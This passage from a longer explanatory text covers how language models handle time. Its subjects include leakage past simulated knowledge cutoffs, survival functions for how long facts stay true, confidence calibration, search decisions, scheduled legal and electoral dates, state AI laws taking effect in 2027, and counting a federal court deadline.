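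Their other test fits this explanation. They took 900 wars, battles and other events from the thirteenth century onwards, all of which Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, and asked whether each had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Thinking step by step raised the average success rate from 72% to 82%. The model only has to recall the year of the event and compare it with the cutoff, so writing the year down is useful. Restating the cutoff and then recalling dated facts did best, at 89.5%. However, the correct answer was always "No", so a model that became more inclined to say no would also have scored higher.

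### Why indirect knowledge is harder to exclude

Direct questions remain easier than indirect ones under a plain instruction, though the size of the gap depends on the scoring. This may be because the answer to a direct question, such as who was president in 2022, appears in the model's training text, often next to the year, and the model has to choose it over later names. For the indirect question about the Tokyo Olympics, the model has to identify that the answer "2021" depends on a pandemic not mentioned in the question, discard that answer, and work out what people would have expected in 2018.

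No study has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for why models trained to reason at length do better. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on about 71% of Gao and colleagues' indirect questions, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers immediately. The two studies disagree about the value of reasoning, perhaps because a model trained to reason can backtrack after using a fact from after the cutoff, whereas GPT-4o kept reasoning from it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) gives a more general reason why such instructions fail: models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff.

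### Measuring what leaks through

Researchers call it leakage when a model uses information from after its assigned cutoff date. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage in three models from 2024. It counted a date or share price only if the model could recall it when given no cutoff. In one task, the model had to imagine that it was shortly before an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, and was asked when the event happened. The only acceptable reply was to decline. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model gave the true date.

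| Model | Date only: one week before | One year before | Told not to use later information: one week | One year | Asked to check its answer: one week | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 12.1 | 38.0 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4 | 86.1 | 97.7 | 71.7 | 20.0 | 3.8 |

Leakage was usually higher when the imagined date was close to the event. In Asai and colleagues' test of historical events, the plain instruction also worked least well on Llama 3.3 70B when the cutoff was in the same year as the event. A model that knows only roughly when an event happened can tell that it came after a cutoff set a year before it, but not after a cutoff set a week before it.

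The task is slightly unfair because a question such as "What was the exact date when the ship ran aground?" implies that the event has happened, so a model could reasonably answer it.

Low leakage can also be misleading, because a model can avoid leaking the true answer by giving an absurd one. In another task, models predicted the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the true price counted as a leak. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, which was more than the price of most of the shares.

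Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used a test that models can't pass with such evasions. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1, questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast both groups equally well. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score (lower is better), but counted only the error in the probability given to "yes", so always answering 50% scores 0.25.

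The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose outcomes could have been in their training text. It worked best on business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%, perhaps because the training text contains more about elections and wars. Human forecasters scored almost the same on the earlier and later questions (0.232 and 0.243), so the later ones were not much harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covers most or all of that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose text ends in September 2024, scored 0.204. But the two did about equally well on events too recent to be in either model's training text.

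Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed most of this, because under the instruction more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited parliamentary votes from that year. The three models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but kept a larger advantage than the other six, 0.097 against 0.067. This is compatible with their good results on Gao and colleagues' questions, which test whether a model can state the answer that fits the cutoff. A forecast can reflect knowledge of later events even when the model doesn't mention them.

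### Choosing facts and forgetting them

Answering for a named date requires a model to choose among the facts it remembers. Answering as if later events had not happened requires it to behave as though it had forgotten some of them. For a model trained on text up to a date T and told to stop at an earlier date t, forgetting would mean

P(answer | trained to T, told to stop at t) = P(answer | trained only to t)

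Telling a model to answer as of a named date can help it choose the older facts, because they are still in its weights. The instruction doesn't remove the newer facts, though, and Li and colleagues' forecasts show that these still affect the answer.

Deleting facts from the weights would not be a general solution. As Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, point out, the same fact is legitimate evidence for one cutoff and forbidden for an earlier one. They therefore trained two Qwen models to select evidence by date. The model lists the facts it relies on, each with a date, and then makes a prediction. For each practice question it writes several answers. If any of them cites a fact from after the cutoff, the reward depends only on the number n of such facts in each answer:

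reward = exp(−0.5 × n)

An answer with no forbidden facts scores 1, and an answer with one scores 0.61. The reward depends mainly on the accuracy of the prediction only when none of the answers contain forbidden facts. For predictions about share prices, athletes' salaries and court cases, this reduced the proportion of forbidden facts from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

That measure covers only the facts a model writes down. The trained models also predicted events too recent for them to know better than untrained models did, which Zhang and Stadie take as evidence of real forecasting skill. Hidden knowledge of the outcomes would produce the same result, and Li and colleagues found this combination of clean reasoning and suspiciously good forecasts. One could test for hidden knowledge by asking the trained models equally difficult questions about events before and after their own training cutoff, and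 checking whether their advantage disappears for the later events.

Training text from after the named date matters more for some uses than for others. It does no harm when a student asks who governed Britain in 2012. But if an investor tests a trading strategy on the share prices of 2020, a model trained on text about the pandemic may badly mislead them. The investor would do better to use a model whose training text ends before 2020, or to wait for events that are not in any model's training text.

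## How long a fact stays true

A year after its training cutoff, a model can still name the capital of France with confidence, but the football club that led the English league in its training data may have lost the lead within a week. Knowing how much time has passed is therefore not enough to tell whether an answer learned in training is still right.

### Lifetimes and survival functions

A fact's lifetime is the length of its validity interval. Past facts of the same kind show which lifetimes are common. The survival function S(d) is the chance that a fact still holds a time d after it became true:

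S(d) = P(lifetime > d)

For a capital city, S(d) is still close to 1 after decades. For a league leader, it is low after a few months.

The simplest survival function assumes a constant rate of change, so that a fact is as likely to change this week as in any other week. If the mean lifetime is L, then

S(d) = exp(−d / L)

Among facts with a mean lifetime of four years, 78% are still true after one year and 37% after four. Half change within 2.8 years, which is less than the mean because a few very long-lived facts raise the mean.

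A model's cutoff usually falls in the middle of a fact's lifetime. If the fact had already been true for a time a at the cutoff, the chance that it still holds a time d later is

S(a + d) / S(a)

With a constant rate this reduces to S(d), so the fact's age doesn't matter and the model can simply count from its cutoff.

Real facts seem to depend on age. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, followed 11,157 pieces of content through old versions of 107 Wikipedia articles. The median lifetime was about six weeks for opening sentences and about ten years for entries in the information boxes beside the articles. Some of the edits must have changed the wording and not the facts, so true lifetimes are probably longer. Wherever content changed at all, older content was less likely to change than newer content. Karhade described this with a Weibull curve:

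S(d) = exp(−(d / τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the timescale. If κ is 1, the rate at which facts change is constant, and if κ is below 1, the rate falls as a fact ages. The fitted values of κ for Wikipedia ranged from 0.17 to 0.70. With κ = 0.5 and a mean lifetime of four years, a new fact has a 49% chance of lasting a year, and a fact that has already lasted eight years has an 89% chance of lasting another. With a constant rate and the same mean lifetime, both chances would be 78%. The rate may fall partly because the data mix different kinds of facts, and the ones that change quickly drop out first, leaving the slower ones.

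### Lowering confidence in old answers

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) introduced the idea of adjusting a language model's confidence according to how long a fact is expected to stay true. Zhang and Choi had a model predict how long a statement stays true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" stays true for four years.

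One study trained BERT, a small older language model, to predict how long a fact stays true. It added "lasting" and two blanks to each statement for the model to fill in. The training examples came from dated entries in Wikidata and from news articles that mentioned a duration, such as a footballer's 12-month contract. On facts from real search queries, the predictions were within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration.

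One version of the predictor gives a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. If c is a system's original confidence in its answer and m is the elapsed time, then

adjusted confidence = c × P(duration ≥ m)

The second factor acts as the survival function at m. Another version predicts a single duration, leaves the confidence unchanged until that duration has passed, and then sets it to zero.

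The purpose of the adjustment is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. In the same way, a model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, Zhang and Choi sorted the answers by confidence, split them into ten groups of equal size, and calculated the expected calibration error:

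ECE = (1/10) × Σ |average confidence − share correct|

The sum runs over the ten groups, and a perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

One test used 322 questions from SituatedQA with known answers for 2018 and 2021. The answer had changed for 157 of them. Two systems were trained on the 2018 answers: T5, which answers from memory, and DPR, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 answers, and DPR's fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. Nothing would have made either system's confidence fall as well.

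The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Adjustment | T5: ECE | T5: AUROC | DPR: ECE | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Single predicted duration | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.268 | 0.601 |
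| Probabilities of durations | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

Using probabilities to adjust confidence halved T5's calibration error and nearly halved DPR's. But lowering confidence equally for every answer achieved more than half of that improvement, so much of the benefit came from lower confidence overall. The adjustment also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stayed the same for T5 and rose slightly for DPR. Even perfect knowledge of which answers had changed did not raise T5's AUROC, which suggests that most of its ranking errors had other causes.

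Zhang and Choi also used the predictions to decide when to look something up. If the predicted chance of a change was at least 50%, DPR searched a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. Otherwise, T5 answered from memory. This combination searched for 45.7% of the questions and got 20.5% right, slightly more than searching every time (19.6%).

*How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) had already studied the problem in databases. It predicted which Wikidata entries were likely to change and suggested attaching a warning to volatile ones, such as Elon Musk's place of residence.

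### Recognising answers that never change

Predicting exactly how long a fact will stay true is difficult, but knowing whether it can change at all is useful. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that the confidence and internal states of six language models differed between facts that can change and facts that can't.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell permanent answers from changeable ones when asked, in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* They collected 4,757 questions, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and had linguists label each answer as permanent or changeable. They put the questions to 12 models in seven languages. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875, on a measure where guessing scores 0.637 and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller classifier trained for the task scored 0.906.

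The classifier made errors on questions with superlatives. It labeled "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as permanent and "What is the oldest currency?" as changeable. It also labeled the number of books by Stephen King as permanent, although he is still writing. Classifying some of these questions requires outside facts, such as whether a person is still alive, because many answers about a person become permanent only when that person dies.

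A yes-or-no label for whether a fact changes would put share prices and heads of state in the same group. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) therefore sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes by the expected time until the answer changes, from "within an hour" to "never". The best of the six models tested, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B produced the reference labels, so these scores partly measure agreement with another model. Human judges agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample.

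The answers to some questions change faster at some times than at others. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games and not at all for years afterwards. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma such questions in two contexts that implied different rates of change. It chose the right class in both contexts only 14.8% of the time.

A model's ordinary confidence is no substitute for an estimate of the lifetime. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models with up to nine billion weights about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners. Existing measures of confidence and correctness identified the facts that had changed since the cutoff barely better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. A constant-rate formula did better. It used the number of changes per year before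 the cutoff, r, and the elapsed time, d:

chance of a change = 1 − exp(−r × d)

This is 1 − S(d) with a mean lifetime of 1/r. It scored 0.709 on facts that had changed before but was useless for the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change.

A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.80 to 0.93. If a system could check only 20% of its answers, this classifier would find 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The classifier can't have detected the changes, which happened after the training text ended, so it presumably picked up signs that a change was likely. It requires access to a model's internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

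### When the elapsed time is also uncertain

A model that hasn't been given the date has only a probability distribution over the elapsed time. The chance that a fact still holds is then a weighted average of the survival function:

P(still true) = Σ P(elapsed time = d) × S(d)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that half a year has passed, a 50% chance that one year has passed and a 20% chance that two years have passed. The table applies these probabilities to three facts that change at constant rates.

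| Elapsed time | Probability | Mean lifetime 100 years | Mean lifetime 4 years | Mean lifetime 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 99.5% | 88.2% | 36.8% |
| 1 year | 50% | 99.0% | 77.9% | 13.5% |
| 2 years | 20% | 98.0% | 60.7% | 1.8% |
| Weighted average | | 99.0% | 77.5% | 18.2% |

The fact with a mean lifetime of four years has about a 78% chance of still being true, and the one with a mean lifetime of six months has an 18% chance. The uncertainty about the date hardly matters for the most stable fact.

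A quicker method is to average the elapsed time first, which gives 1.05 years, and use that in S(d). This gives almost the same result for the four-year fact, 77%, but 12% instead of 18% for the six-month fact, because the shortcut loses most of the contribution from the case where only six months have passed.

These figures assume the model's answer was right at the cutoff. If the model was only 90% sure of it, the 78% falls to 70%.

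### Answering, adding a date or searching

A model with a search tool can reasonably give the answer plainly, attach a date ("As of June 2026, it was ..."), or search first. The best choice depends on the chance, p, that the remembered answer is still right and on how serious an error would be, C.

Take the annoyance of an unnecessary date as the unit of cost. Assume that attaching a date halves the cost of an error, because some users will check before relying on the answer. Assume also that a search costs 3 units in time and money and still gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. The expected costs are

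- plain answer: (1 − p) × C
- answer with a date: 1 + (1 − p) × C/2
- search: 3 + 0.05 × C

Setting these equal in pairs gives the thresholds.

| Cost of an error | Answer plainly | Add a date | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a pub quiz) | p above 50% | p below 50% | never |
| 10 (a work email) | p above 80% | p from 50% to 80% | p below 50% |
| 100 (a legal deadline) | p above 98% | p from 86% to 98% | p below 86% |

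The four-year fact has a 78% chance of still being true, so it can be stated plainly in the quiz but needs a date in the email and a search for the deadline. The six-month fact needs a date even in the quiz and a search in the other two cases. The 100-year fact can be stated plainly in all three. Some of these choices are close. If the mean lifetime were five years instead of four, the chance would rise to 81% and the email would no longer need a date.

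Published rules cover parts of this choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) compares answering with saying "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. With a penalty of 1 point the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 points it is 90%, so the four-year fact passes the first and fails the second. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, compare answering with searching. If γ is a discount for the cost of the search, their rule is to search when

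γ × (accuracy after searching) ≥ accuracy without searching

Both rules depend on reliable probabilities. Ding and colleagues found that one model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.618 on a set of factual questions. Rescaling the confidence scores using questions with known answers reduced the error to 0.029.

Current products differ widely in how readily they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. They then repeated the searched prompts with search turned off. Searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's score for factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. The prompts covered all kinds of subjects, so this isn't a test of outdated facts, but it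 shows that a search can fail to help.

Models probably take into account whether an answer could change. Pletenev and colleagues found that this predicted when GPT-4o would search much better than any measure of uncertainty they tried. The correlations were at least 0.66 for whether the answer could change and at most 0.36 for uncertainty.

### Average lifetimes and single facts

Even an accurate average for a category can be a poor guide to almost every fact in it. Suppose half the managers in a football league last six months on average and the other half seven and a half years. The overall mean is four years, from which the constant-rate formula gives a manager a 78% chance of lasting another year. The correct figure for a newly appointed manager picked at random is 51%. If the manager's group is known, it is 14% for the first group and 88% for the second.

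Zhang and Choi give examples of such errors. Their predictor estimated that the answer to "When did the last volcano erupt in Iceland?" would stay true for ten years. The answer in 2018 was 2010, and only three years passed between 2018 and 2021, so the system's confidence in that answer stayed high. But the 2010 eruption was already eight years past in 2018, and another eruption in March 2021 made the answer outdated. The predictor also estimated that the number of episodes of the television series *Touching Evil* would change within about a year, although the series had ended.

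A model can avoid some of these errors by using details of the particular fact, such as when it became true and whether the person is alive or the series is still running. If a change is scheduled, the model should use the scheduled date instead of the average for that kind of fact. For other facts, the average is still better than assuming that nothing has changed, as long as the model treats it as a rough estimate.

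### Late records

Survival functions also depend on when people record a change. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) studied the delay between a *New York Times* report on an event or person and the first mention of it in Wikipedia. If a model's sources were three months behind at the cutoff, the model should add three months to the elapsed time. In the example above, this lowers the chance that the four-year fact is still true from 78% to 73%, and the chance for the six-month fact from 18% to 11%.

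Recording facts late also distorts estimates of how long they stay true. Shrinivasan and Razniewski examined 200 changes made in 2020 to Wikidata's entries on Premier League footballers. About 9% reflected something that had just changed in the world, 62% were late additions of older facts, and 29% were corrections. Anyone who counted every edit as a real change would have overestimated the rate of change about elevenfold.

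Missing records can make facts seem to stay true longer than they do. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses repeated downloads of the same pages to estimate how quickly web content goes out of date. At first, live scores and prices appeared to change more slowly than news because the fastest-changing pages, such as live scoreboards, had blocked the downloads.

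### Why not warn about everything

How long a fact will stay true is so hard to estimate that a developer might prefer to have the model add the same warning to every answer, but Zhang and Choi's test of GPT-4 shows the problem with this. They told the model that its cutoff was September 2021 and the current date was May 2023, then asked it the SituatedQA questions. It mentioned its cutoff or lack of real-time information in 86% of its replies. Zhang and Choi counted all of these as refusals, though some may have included an answer.

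The warning appeared for 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and for 79% of the rest. About 49% of the answers had changed overall, and by Bayes' rule, the share among questions that drew the warning was only 53%. The comparison is imperfect because the changes that mattered for GPT-4 were those after September 2021, but answers that changed in one three-year period are probably more likely to change in the next.

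A more useful warning gives the age of the information and how quickly it may change, so the user knows what to check and why. An example is "As of June 2026, the manager was ..., but managers in this league often last less than a year."

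## Facts that change on a schedule

A fact's average lifetime is a poor guide to when it will change if it can change only on certain dates. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January every fourth year, so a change of president is very unlikely on 19 January 2029 and very likely a day later. Assuming a constant rate of change would spread that chance evenly over the term.

A procedural calendar is a set of rules that fixes in advance when a fact may or must change. Constitutions, statutes, tax codes and court rules contain such calendars. People write about the dates long before they arrive, so a language model can learn in training about some changes that will happen after its cutoff.

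| Calendar | What the rules fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| American presidency | The end of each term | Who takes office next, and whether a president dies or resigns early |
| British House of Commons | The latest date for the next general election | The actual date and the winner |
| A new law | The day it takes effect | Whether lawmakers or courts change it first |
| American federal income tax | Returns for one year are normally due on 15 April of the next | Extensions, and postponements after disasters |

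Some facts that change on a schedule can also change at other times. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022 without a general election, so a model that relied only on the election calendar would have missed both changes.

### The chance of change around a fixed date

The survival function from the previous section can include scheduled dates. Let d be the elapsed time in years, λ the yearly rate of unscheduled changes, and p_i the chance that the fact changes on scheduled date i. Then

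P(still true) = exp(−λ × d) × Π (1 − p_i)

The product runs over the scheduled dates that have passed since the cutoff. If none has passed, it equals 1.

This example uses an invented state governor whose four-year term ends on 20 January 2027, and a model whose training text ends on 30 June 2026. It assumes that governors leave early at a rate of 2% a year and that a new governor takes over at the end of a term 40% of the time. The last column spreads the same total chance of change evenly over four years.

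| Present date | With the calendar | At a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| 19 January 2027 | 98.9% | 92.1% |
| 21 January 2027 | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| 30 June 2027 | 58.8% | 86.3% |

The chance that the governor is still in office falls by about 40 points at the handover date, but by only half a point over the next five months. An error of months in the model's estimate of the present date therefore hardly matters if it doesn't cross the handover date, while an error of two days that does cross it can make the answer badly wrong. If the governor can't stand again, p is 100%, and the model can be sure that someone else holds the office after 20 January.

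When the model doesn't know the present date, it could average over the two cases. If it is 70% sure that the handover has passed, it would give the governor about a 71% chance of still being in office. But a conditional answer is more useful: "Her term runs until 20 January 2027. After that, the governor is whoever won the election in November 2026." Barring an early departure or a disputed result, this answer is correct both before and after that date.

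### When the date has passed but the outcome is unknown

In that example, the model can infer that a term has ended but not who won. Its information about new laws can have a similar gap. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, the Illinois legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 315, on 29 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 6 July. Training text that ends in June 2026 could include the vote but not the signature.

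The Illinois constitution gives the legislature 30 days to send a bill to the governor, who then has 60 days to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law. Ninety days from 29 May is 27 August, so in December 2026 the model can work out that the governor's deadline has passed, though not what the governor did. It can reply that the bill is probably law, since governors sign most bills, and suggest checking. It would be wrong to say the bill is still waiting for a decision.

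A scheduled event may also happen late, as the Tokyo Olympics did, or not at all. One section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report by 1 January 2027 on a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the section becomes operative only if the state sets aside money for it. On 2 January 2027, a model that knows only the statute can correctly say that the due date has passed, but it has no grounds for saying that the report exists or that anyone had to write it.

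### From the calendar to an answer

Suppose a user asks in February 2027, "What's the standard deduction for my tax return?" A model can reach an answer in five steps.

1. Identify the calendar and the jurisdiction. "Standard deduction" is an American term, so the question is probably about US federal income tax, which for most people follows the calendar year. Britain's tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April.
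2. Fix the present date. Here the system prompt gives 10 February 2027.
3. Place that date among the calendar's dates. In February, Americans file returns for the year that has just ended, so the user needs the figure for 2026.
4. Check for exceptions and amendments. Congress sometimes changes a figure after the year has begun. In July 2025 it raised the 2025 deduction for single people from $15,000 to $15,750.
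5. Answer and name the date assumed, for example: "For the 2026 return, which you would file by 15 April 2027, the deduction is ..."

A model that knows the date can still fail at the third step by giving the 2027 figure. This is the error described earlier, in which a model uses the present date for a question about another period. It is easy to make here because the user never mentions 2026.

People can sometimes still act after a deadline has passed. An American who asks in December 2026 whether she can still file her 2025 tax return has missed the April deadline and the October deadline for people with an extension. She can still file, though she may owe a penalty.

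### Grok and the ballot deadlines

Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, a false answer from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was circulating online. It stated that "the ballot deadline has passed for several states" and listed nine: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that this wrongly suggested Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot.

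The secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee elections in their states, complained to Musk in a letter dated 5 August (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They wrote that the deadlines in all nine states had not yet passed and that there was still time to change the candidates for president and vice-president. Grok repeated the error for more than a week, until X corrected it on 31 July. Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it displayed a notice to verify its answers, but screenshots and reposts reached millions of people.

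The secretaries did not explain the error. Grok may have used the primary calendar instead of the general election calendar. All nine states had already held their presidential primaries, so the deadlines for entering them had passed, but the deadlines for parties to name their November candidates had not. If so, Grok failed at the first step, and knowing the correct date could not have prevented the error. Alternatively, Grok may have invented the list or repeated a false post.

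The secretaries asked X to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, as OpenAI's ChatGPT already did. X then changed Grok, the Associated Press reported (Fernando, 2024). According to The Decoder (2024), Grok began directing users who searched for election terms to Vote.gov, a federal government site. Sending voters to these sites is a sensible precaution, but both deal mainly with registering and voting, so neither directly gives the deadline for a party to name its candidate.

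The letter documents one false answer from a 2024 product, so it can't show how often chatbots get election dates wrong. But it illustrates how a false claim that a deadline has passed can do harm. Someone who believes the claim may not check it, and the real deadline may be closer or have passed by the time the correction arrives.

### Three AI laws and 1 January 2027

Answering a question about a new law requires distinguishing whether the law is enacted, in force or applicable. A law is enacted once it has completed the legislative process, usually with a governor's signature. It is in force from its effective date, which may be months later. It applies to a particular company only if it is in force, the company falls within its terms and the duty in question has begun.

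California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models. All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The text gives no general starting date, so the state's default rule applies. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600* reproduces that rule, under which an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from its enactment. Urgency statutes and a few other kinds take effect at once. Ninety days from 29 September end on 28 December, so SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) gives the same date.

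Lawyers also distinguish a statute's effective date from its operative date, when its instructions start to apply. In California, the state constitution determines the effective date and the legislature chooses the operative date, according to *People v. Verba*, a 2012 judgment quoted in Capitol Weekly. For example, the law containing the CalCompute section has been in force since January 2026, but the section has no effect without funding.

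New York's RAISE Act is harder to date. *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) says that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025. The Act was originally to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which was 19 March 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *BLS EOY Wrap Up 2025* (2026) accordingly gave March 2026 as the starting date.

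However, Hochul approved the Act as part of a deal. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. The second bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), appeared on 8 January. It rewrote the Act and replaced the 90-day clause with a fixed date, 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

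A model whose training text ends in January 2026, such as Claude Fable 5, might know only the original clause. Asked in December 2026 whether the RAISE Act was in force, it could count the 90 days correctly but wrongly answer that the Act had applied since March. The mistake would be in the fourth step, the check for amendments. Text written after the second bill appeared could also mislead the model. On 28 January, Palfreyman was still telling companies to prepare for a 2026 effective date.

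Under the original clause, the Act took effect on 19 March, eight days before the governor signed the change. A lawyer asking which text was in force on 23 March 2026 would therefore need a more careful answer than someone asking which text is in force today.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some of its duties start a year later. From 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. From 1 January 2028, it must also publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year.

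The table assumes a company that already counts as a large developer and operates in all three states.

| Duty | 31 Dec 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | 1 Jan 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California: report serious incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York: publish a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York: report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
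| Illinois: file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois: report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois: publish a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Illinois: hire an independent auditor | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the company asks a chatbot whether New York and Illinois require it to publish a framework. On 31 December 2026, a good answer is that neither state does yet, but both have enacted laws that take effect the next day. On 1 January 2027, a good answer is that New York does, and that Illinois's law is in force but won't require a framework until 2028. A model that assumes the duty starts when the law takes effect would be wrong about Illinois throughout 2027.

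Whether a company counts as a large developer also depends on the date. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer at the start of 2028. In Illinois, the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. For this company, that is 31 March 2028, counting the leap day.

Congress could override all of these dates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The draft alone changes nothing, but a list of state dates would not show whether Congress had since passed such a law. A model with a search tool should check for one before telling a company what the law requires.

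### A court deadline on Christmas Day

Court deadlines depend on rules for counting days. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in American federal courts, a defendant normally has 21 days to answer a complaint after being served, or formally given the court papers. Rule 6(a) excludes the day of service from the count and, if the last day falls on a weekend or legal holiday, extends the deadline to the next day that is neither. A defendant served on Friday 4 December 2026 would normally have until Monday 28 December to answer, because the 21st day is Christmas Day and the next two days are a weekend.

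1. The day of service doesn't count, so day 1 is Saturday 5 December.
2. Weekends and holidays do count along the way, so day 21 is Friday 25 December.
3. If the last day is a Saturday, a Sunday or a legal holiday, the period runs on to the next day that is none of these.
4. Christmas Day is a legal holiday and a weekend follows it, so the answer is due on Monday 28 December.

On Sunday 27 December, 23 days after service, the defendant can still file on time. A model that only compared the 23 days with the 21-day limit would wrongly answer that she had missed the deadline.

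Counting the day of service as day 1 gives 24 December, which is too early but harmless. Counting only working days is more dangerous because it gives 6 January 2027, and a defendant who waited until then could lose the case by default.

Exceptions can change this deadline too. If the president declared 28 December a holiday, the deadline would move to the 29th. A defendant who agreed to waive formal service would have 60 days from the date of the request, and one in a California state court would usually have 30 days from service. For electronic filing, the last day ends at midnight in the court's time zone, which may not be the user's. A chatbot should therefore give the deadline along with the court, date of service and rule it has assumed.

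### Counting days and splitting dates

All these examples need date arithmetic. This is usually done by converting each date into a running count of days, adding or subtracting, and converting the result back into a date. Uneven month lengths and leap years make this difficult. Weekdays are easier because they repeat every seven days. For example, the date 21 days after a Friday is also a Friday, because 21 days is exactly three weeks.

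Language models have an extra difficulty because the tokens they process often cut across the parts of a date. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312, which some models split into 202, 503 and 12. The middle token contains the last digit of the year and the whole month. To use the date, the model has to put the year, month and day back together internally.

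They scored how badly each model's tokens break up a date, compared with a clean split into year, month and day:

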